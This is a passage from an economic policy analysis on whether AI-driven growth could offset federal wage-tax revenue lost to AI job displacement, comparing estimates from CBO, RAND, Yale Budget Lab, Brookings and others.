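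**Firms that use AI.** If AI were causing the decline, young workers should do worse at firms that have adopted it. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared employment trends at firms that had and hadn't adopted AI chatbots. They found no difference, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest one. This is strong evidence about chatbots but weaker evidence about the AI agents that companies began using widely in 2026. The comparison would also miss any effect that was the same at all firms.

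An earlier version of their work casts some doubt on Michel's argument that better tools raise pay. As Fortune (2025) reported, they matched survey answers from workers in 11 occupations to Danish records of hours and pay. AI saved its users 3 percent of their time on average, and only 3 to 7 percent of the productivity gain reached their paychecks. Together, these imply a raise of 0.1 to 0.2 percent, though pay may need more time to adjust.

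The America First Policy Institute goes further and concludes that any effect of AI on total employment has probably been positive. Its main evidence is the payments company Ramp's study of more than 21,000 US firms, in which firms that adopted AI grew their staff by 10.2 percent over the next two years. The heaviest users increased entry-level staff by 12 percent. As the institute acknowledges, growing firms may be more likely to buy AI. A firm can also grow by taking customers from a competitor that then cuts its staff, so hiring by adopters doesn't show whether total employment rose.

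The institute also counts jobs from building data centers, including more than 110,000 construction jobs in 2024. These jobs add to labor income now, but their number depends on how much companies build each year and has little bearing on whether the finished data centers will replace office workers.

Brookings calls current research on AI and the demand for labor inconclusive. Most studies rank occupations by exposure to AI and compare their trends, so they can't separate AI's effects from those of anything else that has affected office work since 2022. The evidence does rule out a large fall in total employment or pay by mid-2026.

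Layoffs may also come later, during a recession. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed stable in good times, fell in recessions and didn't recover. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point increase in the national unemployment rate. If AI follows this pattern, stable employment during an expansion doesn't mean that the tax base is safe.

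### What laid-off workers earn later

RAND's scenarios assume that displaced workers either find jobs at similar pay or find none. After past layoffs, workers usually lost some of their earnings but not all. In a 1993 study, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms. Years later, those workers still earned about 25 percent less than if they had kept their jobs.

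If AI displaced 10 percent of workers and each permanently lost a quarter of their pay, total labor income would fall by 2.5 percent. The lawyer earning $300,000 would find work at $225,000, and federal tax on the salary would drop from $100,612 to about $72,900. Across the economy, labor taxes would fall by about 0.3 percent of GDP, or roughly $100 billion a year. That is about a quarter of what the government would lose if the displaced workers never worked again. The Pennsylvania workers had spent at least six years with their employers, so people who had spent less time with one employer might lose less.

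Laid-off workers lose more earnings when unemployment is high. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that men laid off when unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the next two decades, while those laid off when it was above 8 percent lost 2.8 years' worth. If Briggs is right that employers will wait for a recession to replace people with AI, many workers will lose their jobs at a time when layoffs reduce earnings the most.

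Technology also seems to make the losses worse. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska (2023) used the skills that employers list in online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation had changed. They attributed 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lacked the new skills moved to occupations that still needed their old ones but paid less. Korinek and his co-authors cite this research and note that their model omits such losses. In the model, a displaced worker immediately earns the full wage of the new occupation, so their estimate that total pay barely changes in the extreme scenario is probably too high.

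Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, counted 37.1 million workers in highly exposed jobs. About 26.5 million of them are in jobs whose workers are generally well placed to change jobs, based on factors such as savings, age, skills and local opportunities. Another 6.1 million, mostly clerical and administrative workers, are poorly placed, and 86 percent of those are women. Clerical workers would suffer most from displacement, but the budget depends far more on well-paid professionals. A lawyer with savings and broad skills can wait for a good offer, but that offer may still be well below $300,000.

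Studies of layoffs don't cover people who never get a first job. The closest evidence is on graduates who start work in a recession. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that these graduates in Canada earned about 9 percent less at first, and that the gap closed within about ten years. They caught up because employers started hiring again and the graduates moved to better firms. If AI permanently replaced junior work, graduates would have fewer jobs at better firms to move to.

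### Telling temporary from permanent displacement

Temporary and permanent displacement both begin with fewer jobs in exposed occupations, so they are hard to distinguish at first. Pay in other occupations can help. If displaced workers are moving to work where people are still needed, employers there should be hiring more and, as in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, pay should grow faster than usual. If pay stagnated in both exposed and other occupations while output and profits kept rising, that would suggest a lasting fall in the demand for labor.

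A recession would make this test less reliable because it holds down hiring and pay everywhere. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job fell from about 80 percent before the 2008 recession to about 75 percent, and took until 2019 to recover. A temporary loss can therefore last a decade, and someone in 2012 could easily have mistaken this one for a permanent loss. The best evidence would come from following the same people for five years or more, to see whether laid-off workers regained their old pay and whether young people who missed a first office job caught up with earlier graduates.

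The government collects much of the data this would require, but it is spread across separate sources. According to Equitable Growth, a think tank that studies inequality, linked federal records can track workers from one employer to the next and through unemployment. These records arrive four to six months late and list each worker's industry but not occupation, so they don't distinguish a law firm's lawyers from its receptionists. Wage records also leave out independent contractors. Some states have begun adding job titles and hours to their wage records. The monthly household survey asks about occupations, but America First Policy Institute notes that it covers only tens of thousands of households, too few to track a single occupation reliably, and that fewer people answer it each year.

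Unemployment claims are a poor warning signal too. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims didn't rise with unemployment in 2026, which researchers attribute to differences in state rules. New graduates usually can't claim benefits because they have no work history, so if AI mainly reduced hiring, claims would barely rise.

Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025 to fill part of this gap. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department about layoffs caused by AI and positions left unfilled because of it. The Center Square reported in July 2026 that the bill had been stalled in the Senate committee responsible for labor since its introduction. It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it by then. The America First Policy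 Institute supports a similar requirement, limited to five years, for firms with more than 500 employees.

Even if the bill passed, companies would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. Some might blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, to impress investors, or blame weak demand to avoid bad publicity. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the CBO, told The Center Square that more data would help, but that attempts to work out why people lost their jobs are generally "not very successful, and also not very relevant." He is largely right that the reasons are not very relevant to the federal budget. Adding job titles to the linked wage records would show whether displaced lawyers and programmers returned to their earlier pay, and therefore paid as much tax as before, even if no one knew why their pay had fallen.

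## Whether faster growth would replace lost wage taxes

If AI made the economy grow fast enough, the government could collect more tax even as workers' share of income fell. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Group of 20 meeting in North Carolina that growth is the only way out of record debt, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?* RAND did not treat growth as a separate question, but several other groups of economists did in 2026. They generally found that AI-driven growth would improve the budget even if most of the new income went to owners of capital, but none expected it to close the deficit.

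### The growth CBO already expects

CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that real GDP, which excludes inflation, will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. According to Dynan and colleagues, that projection assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage point a year to growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the amount businesses produce from a given amount of labor and capital. In their paper, an extra 0.5 points of annual TFP growth makes GDP about 5 percent larger after a decade. The AI gain in CBO's projection should therefore make GDP about 1 percent larger by 2036 and add roughly $80 billion to that year's revenue.

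Even with this help, CBO (2026) expects the deficit to grow from $1.9 trillion in 2026 to $3.1 trillion in 2036, and debt to rise from 101 to 120 percent of GDP. Third Way combined estimates from CBO and the Penn Wharton Budget Model and calculated that AI could reduce debt by about $435 billion by 2035 compared with a world without AI, which is less than 1 percent of the debt CBO expects.

The Trump administration expects growth of 3.0 percent a year, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank. If the administration were right, GDP would be about 12 percent larger in 2036 than CBO projects. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that the government will collect 17.8 percent of GDP that year. At that rate, the extra growth would bring in about $1 trillion, a third of the projected deficit.

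AI had not produced growth of that kind by the middle of 2026. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on overall productivity was still small, and they attributed a recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predated the spread of generative AI. But most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, so the finding is weak evidence about the effects of heavy use.

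### Revenue in 2030

Iselin and Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab looked at how the current tax system would handle AI-driven growth over the next few years. In their slow-growth scenario, revenue in 2030 barely changes. In their rapid-growth scenario, GDP grows 3.3 percent a year while the labor share falls, and revenue in 2030 is $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, above CBO's baseline. Axios points out that CBO expects a deficit that year about ten times the size of that revenue gain.

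The gain would be roughly twice as large, about $430 billion, if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. So rapid growth would bring in only about half the revenue it could, because the new income goes disproportionately to capital.

If rapid growth started in 2027, GDP in 2030 would be about 6 percent, or $2.2 trillion, above the baseline. A rough calculation from the same numbers puts the tax collected on each extra dollar of GDP at about 10 cents, compared with 19 cents if the shares stayed fixed. Because the government collects almost 18 cents on the average dollar of GDP, revenue would rise in dollars but fall by nearly half a percentage point as a share of GDP.

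Iselin and Nunn add that revenue would rise if AI widened the pay gap between high and low earners, and fall if AI narrowed it. AI might narrow the gap if RAND is right that well-paid workers will lose the most.

A separate, simple budget model from the Yale Budget Lab in May 2026 used forecasts from a survey of economists and technologists and also covered spending. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), debt would level off as a share of GDP if productivity grew by a strong 2.5 percent a year without mass unemployment. If many people lost their jobs and the government supported them, the budget would still improve, but by less. Martha Gimbel, the lab's executive director, told Fortune (2026) that AI was unlikely to be "some kind of free, infinite money tree," and that the outcome would depend on the size of the productivity gain and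 how much the government had to spend in response.

### Debt after 30 years

Dynan and colleagues looked further ahead, to 2056, when CBO expects debt to reach 175 percent of GDP. They created four scenarios to illustrate what AI might do, but did not say how likely any of them was.

In the mildest scenario, AI adds 0.5 points a year to total factor productivity growth, and everyone's income rises in proportion. GDP is about 16 percent larger after 30 years, and debt reaches 136 percent of GDP. If all the extra income goes to the top fifth of households instead, debt reaches only 126 percent. Debt is lower with more inequality because Dynan and colleagues apply a 25.9 percent tax rate to the extra income, the average federal rate for the top fifth, rather than the 20.6 percent average for all households.

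A further scenario keeps the same growth and inequality but adds job losses. Unemployment is 1 percentage point higher and labor force participation 1 point lower, so about 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any given time. Debt still reaches 126 percent of GDP. The job losses appear to cost the government nothing because Dynan and colleagues assume that the remaining workers make up the lost output, for example by working longer hours, and leave out any extra spending on benefits such as food assistance. They acknowledge that debt would fall by less if the job losses reduced GDP.

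Debt also ends at 126 percent of GDP in the scenario hardest on workers. In that scenario, AI adds twice as much to TFP growth, but all the extra income goes to lightly taxed capital. By then, GDP is 35 percent larger, unemployment is 2 percentage points higher and participation is 4 points lower, which leaves about 6 percent fewer workers.

That last result is probably too favorable, because it ignores that displaced workers' old pay would be taxed less once it became profit. Dynan and colleagues note this and suggest the effect may be small if the displaced workers are mostly low-paid. But if 6 percent of all pay, or about 2.8 percent of GDP, moved gradually from a 25 percent tax rate to a 15 percent rate, the lost revenue would add about 4 points of GDP to the debt over 30 years, before interest. If that pay had been taxed at 32 percent, the rate for the $300,000 lawyer's job, the lost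 revenue would add about 7 points.

### Why most of the improvement comes from spending

Higher tax revenue explains little of the improvement in federal debt. In the scenario where everyone's income rises proportionally, debt ends up 39 percentage points of GDP lower than in CBO's baseline. About 30 of those points come from noninterest federal spending growing more slowly than GDP. Another 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. Only 2 come from revenue growing faster than GDP.

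Suppose, for example, that GDP is $100, revenue is $17.50 and spending is $23, so the deficit is 5.5 percent of GDP. AI then makes GDP 10 percent larger, and revenue rises with it to $19.25. If spending stays at $23, the deficit falls to $3.75, or 3.4 percent of GDP. If spending also rises by 10 percent, the deficit is $6.05, which is still 5.5 percent of GDP. Revenue rises in both cases, but the deficit shrinks relative to GDP only if spending grows more slowly than GDP.

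Dynan and colleagues expect spending to lag behind GDP for several reasons, some of them written into law and others conventions that budget analysts use:

- Social Security sets a new retiree's first benefit according to past wages, but afterwards raises it only with prices. If AI made wages grow faster after 2030, someone who had already retired by then would get no larger benefit.
- CBO's analysis of faster growth holds Medicare spending unchanged for ten years, and lets it rise with GDP per person only after that.
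- Fewer people would be poor enough to qualify for Medicaid.
- Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and which covers defense, research and transportation, rises only with inflation for the first ten years. By 2056 it falls to 4.5 percent of GDP, from 6.1 percent in 2025.

Congress may not let spending fall this far relative to GDP. Nondefense discretionary spending has shown no trend as a share of GDP over the past six decades, and neither has spending on benefit programs other than Social Security and the major health programs. Defense spending has shown no trend over the past three decades. Voters have apparently wanted better roads and schools as their incomes rose, and the government has to pay its engineers and nurses more when private employers do. Dynan and colleagues therefore warn that the budget improvement from faster growth may be partly illusory. If all spending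 kept pace with GDP, debt in the mildest scenario would be about 166 percent of GDP rather than 136 percent, and faster growth would have done little for the budget.

Most of the benefit from growth in these projections comes from retirees and public services getting a smaller share of a richer economy, which weakens the claim that growth would replace the wage taxes lost to AI. Congress would have to accept that smaller share for 30 years, which would be especially hard if millions of people had also lost their jobs.

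### What AI could cost the budget

The conclusions are similar over ten years, although growth has less time to take effect. In the Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) modeled an ordinary productivity boom, one that disrupts the labor market, one that mainly improves health, and a combination of all three. They found that a once-in-a-generation boom could reduce the annual deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. CBO expects the deficit to reach 6.7 percent of GDP by 2036, so the boom could lower that year's deficit by nearly 5 percent of GDP, or $2.2 trillion, compared with the baseline.

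They also found that five side effects of AI could offset more than half of that gain. People might live longer and collect benefits for more years, displaced workers might need support, income might shift from labor to capital, interest rates might rise, and an AI arms race might increase defense spending. Bove (2026) reports in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* that by 2036 there could be 3 million more people of retirement age and 6 million fewer people working, and interest could cost an extra $60 billion. Defense could cost an extra $350 billion over the decade.

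These amounts explain less than half of the loss. By 2036 the average worker will pay roughly $30,000 a year in labor taxes, so losing 6 million workers would cost about $180 billion. If each additional retiree cost $60,000 in Social Security and Medicare, the longer lives would cost another $180 billion. Interest and a year's share of the defense spending bring the total to about $450 billion, but the loss is $1.1 trillion, half of the $2.2 trillion gain. Aid to displaced workers and lower output from a smaller workforce would account for some of the rest. The shift of income toward capital is probably the largest item, which fits Iselin and Nunn's finding that this shift halves the revenue gain.

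Income from capital can still bring in a lot of tax for a while. Bove notes that capital gains taxes were the main reason revenue rose during the technology boom of the 1990s, when investors sold shares at high prices. The improvement in the budget disappeared within a decade. An AI boom could produce a similar surge, which Congress might easily mistake for a lasting replacement for wage taxes.

Jessica Riedl, an economist and Brookings fellow, is more skeptical about the gains. In *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget* (2026), Riedl assumes that AI adds 1 point a year to productivity growth, about as much as the technology boom did from 1995 to 2005. That would raise revenue by $143 billion in 2028 and $834 billion, or 1.8 percent of GDP, in 2036. Riedl adds some savings on government administration and subtracts about $250 billion for displaced workers and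 $240 billion for higher interest rates. Including the interest saved by borrowing less, Riedl estimates a net gain of about $600 billion a year.

Riedl compares this with a projected 2036 deficit of $4.4 trillion, well above CBO's projection of $3.1 trillion. CBO must assume that current laws stay the same, while Riedl assumes that current policies continue. The net gain would cover about 14 percent of Riedl's deficit or 19 percent of CBO's.

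The amount for displaced workers is the midpoint of a range. Riedl doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment permanently, but thinks it could leave 2 to 3 million experienced workers jobless at a given time, or push 4 to 5 million younger people into worse jobs or out of work. Helping these workers and losing their taxes could use up 15 to 40 percent of the new revenue, while a universal payment of $3,000 a year would use up all of it.

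Riedl also doubts that AI will make government much cheaper. Cutting a tenth of the federal civilian workforce would save about $30 billion a year, and better fraud detection would save another $20 billion to $50 billion, but the cost of buying and installing the systems could cancel those savings for a decade. Health care looks more promising because administration accounts for about a quarter of national health spending. But hospitals and insurers have often kept efficiency gains for themselves, and patients who live longer eventually need more care.

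Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that "the budget may balance without us doing anything because there's so much growth." Riedl calculates that annual productivity growth would have to rise permanently from 1.5 percent to about 5.5 percent for growth alone to balance the budget. Change that rapid would also be the most likely to displace enough workers to prompt demands for a universal income.

### Interest rates

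These studies differ most on interest rates. An AI boom leads companies to borrow more for chips, data centers and power plants, which tends to raise the rate the government pays too. But foreign investors might send money to the United States to share in the boom, which would hold rates down.

Riedl assumes interest rates would rise by 0.4 points if productivity grew a full point faster. In CBO's analysis, which Dynan and colleagues follow, rates rise about as much as TFP growth does. A full-point rise in rates would add about $560 billion a year in interest on the roughly $56 trillion of debt CBO expects in 2036, once the government had refinanced it. That is two-thirds of the $834 billion in new revenue Riedl expects from the faster growth. If rates didn't rise at all, debt in the mildest 30-year scenario would be another 12 points of GDP lower.

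For this reason, growth helps less when debt is higher. A one-percentage-point rise in interest rates eventually cost a third of a percent of GDP when debt was a third of GDP, but it costs 1.2 percent when debt is 120 percent of GDP.

### Why RAND finds losses and the others find gains

The table compares these estimates with RAND's case in which AI displaces 10 percent of workers. "Point" means a percentage point of annual growth above the baseline, unless otherwise noted in the row.

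| Scenario | Growth | Displacement | Who gets the income | Horizon | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, baseline | 0.1 point of TFP from AI, already included | No separate figure | No separate figure | 2036 | Debt rises from 101% to 120% of GDP |
| Iselin and Nunn, slow growth | Small boost | No separate figure | No separate figure | 2030 | Little change in revenue |
| Iselin and Nunn, rapid growth | GDP grows 3.3% a year | No separate figure | Labor share falls | 2030 | Revenue $216 billion higher |
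| Dynan and colleagues, shared gains | 0.5 point of TFP | None | Everyone, in proportion | 2056 | Debt 39% of GDP lower |
| Dynan and colleagues, unequal gains | 0.5 point of TFP | None | Workers and owners in the top fifth | 2056 | Debt 49% of GDP lower |
| Dynan and colleagues, job losses | 0.5 point of TFP | 2% of workers | Workers and owners in the top fifth | 2056 | Debt 49% of GDP lower |
| Dynan and colleagues, gains to capital | 1 point of TFP | 6% of workers | Owners in the top fifth | 2056 | Debt 49% of GDP lower |
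| Harris and colleagues, ordinary boom | Once-in-a-generation boom | None | Broadly shared | 2036 | Deficit $2.2 trillion lower |
| Harris and colleagues, with AI's side effects | Once-in-a-generation boom | 6 million fewer workers | Shift toward capital | 2036 | Less than half of that gain |
| Riedl | 1 point of productivity | 2 to 5 million people jobless or in worse jobs | No separate figure | 2036 | Deficit about $600 billion lower |
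| Price and Suresh, new jobs | From displaced workers' new output | 10% of workers, temporarily | AI owners or customers | No date | Revenue up to 1.0% of GDP higher |
| Price and Suresh, no new jobs | None | 10% of workers, permanently | AI owners or customers | No date | Revenue 1.3% to 1.6% of GDP lower |

RAND projects revenue losses and the other studies project gains largely because they set up the problem differently. Price and Suresh vary jobs and AI prices. In their scenarios without new jobs, the economy produces no more than before, and income moves to AI owners or customers who pay less tax on it, so revenue has to fall. The other economists start with a baseline and add growth. Each extra dollar of income brings in some tax, even at the low rates on capital income, so this setup almost guarantees that revenue rises.

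RAND also finds a gain when displaced workers get new jobs and AI owners charge monopoly prices. The disagreement is over whether displaced workers will find other work.

Productivity statistics alone can't show whether growth is replacing lost wage taxes, because output per worker also rises when displaced workers stay idle and GDP doesn't grow. If that happened to 10 percent of workers over ten years, productivity growth would be about 1 percentage point a year higher, the same increase as in Riedl's estimate. Riedl's estimate of $834 billion in new revenue assumes that nearly everyone keeps working, so higher productivity raises GDP. RAND's worst case has the same rise in productivity but no growth in GDP, and a revenue loss equal to about $750 billion in 2036.

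GDP growth is therefore a better sign than productivity growth that the tax base will not shrink. Harris and colleagues likewise found that GDP growth affects projected deficits far more than any other variable in their model.

### How much growth would replace the lost taxes

It is possible to estimate how much new income the economy would need to make up for a given loss of wage taxes. Suppose 5 percent of GDP moves from pay to profit, slightly more than in RAND's 10 percent case. The new income needed, as a share of GDP, is

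*s* × (*L* − *K*) ÷ *N*

where *s* is the share of GDP that moves, *L* is the tax rate on the lost pay, *K* is the rate on the profit that replaces it, and *N* is the rate on the new income from growth.

Dynan and colleagues use tax rates of 25.9 percent on the wages of well-off households and 15 percent on capital income. At those rates, the government loses about 11 cents of revenue for each dollar that shifts from wages to capital, or 0.55 percent of GDP in total. If the income from extra growth also goes to capital and is taxed at 15 percent, the economy has to be 3.6 percent larger than it would otherwise have been to replace that revenue. Over ten years, that takes about 0.36 percentage points of extra growth a year.

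The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions. One row uses an 11 percent tax rate, which is roughly the share of profits in the national accounts that the corporate tax collects. In the last row, none of the lost pay becomes taxable profit.

| Case | Tax on lost pay | Tax on profit replacing it | Tax on new income | New income needed, share of GDP | Extra growth a year for ten years |
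|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New income shared as it is now | 25.9% | 15% | 20.6% | 2.6% | 0.26 points |
| New income goes to capital | 25.9% | 15% | 15% | 3.6% | 0.36 points |
| Lost jobs like the $300,000 lawyer's | 32% | 15% | 15% | 5.7% | 0.55 points |
| Capital pays only 11% | 25.9% | 11% | 11% | 6.8% | 0.66 points |
| At-cost pricing | 25.9% | 0% | 15% | 8.6% | 0.83 points |

Growth of this size is plausible. In the milder scenarios of Dynan and colleagues, AI makes GDP about 5 percent larger after ten years, which would be enough in the first two cases and almost enough in the third. Making up for at-cost pricing would take stronger growth. So if Congress only wanted to collect as many dollars as CBO's baseline projects, faster growth could well replace the lost wage taxes.

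But that is enough only if spending doesn't grow along with the economy. If Congress keeps spending steady as a share of GDP, as it has for many programs, revenue has to keep its share too. The new income needed is then

*s* × (*L* − *K*) ÷ (*N* − *R*)

where *R* is revenue as a share of GDP, 17.8 percent in CBO's projection for 2036. If the government taxes new income at 15 percent, no amount of growth is enough, because each extra dollar of GDP brings in less than the average dollar already does. Faster growth then makes the gap wider. Even if the new income were shared as income is now and taxed at 20.6 percent, GDP would have to be almost 20 percent larger, which would take about 1.8 points of extra growth a year for ten years.

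A moderately higher tax on capital would greatly reduce the growth needed to replace lost wage taxes. At 22 percent instead of 15, the government would lose only about 4 cents of each dollar that moved from pay to profit, and would collect more than the average on each new dollar. GDP would have to be about 4.6 percent larger after ten years, slightly less than in the milder scenarios of Dynan and colleagues. This estimate excludes the revenue the higher rate would raise from existing capital income, and it ignores that the rate might reduce growth by discouraging investment.
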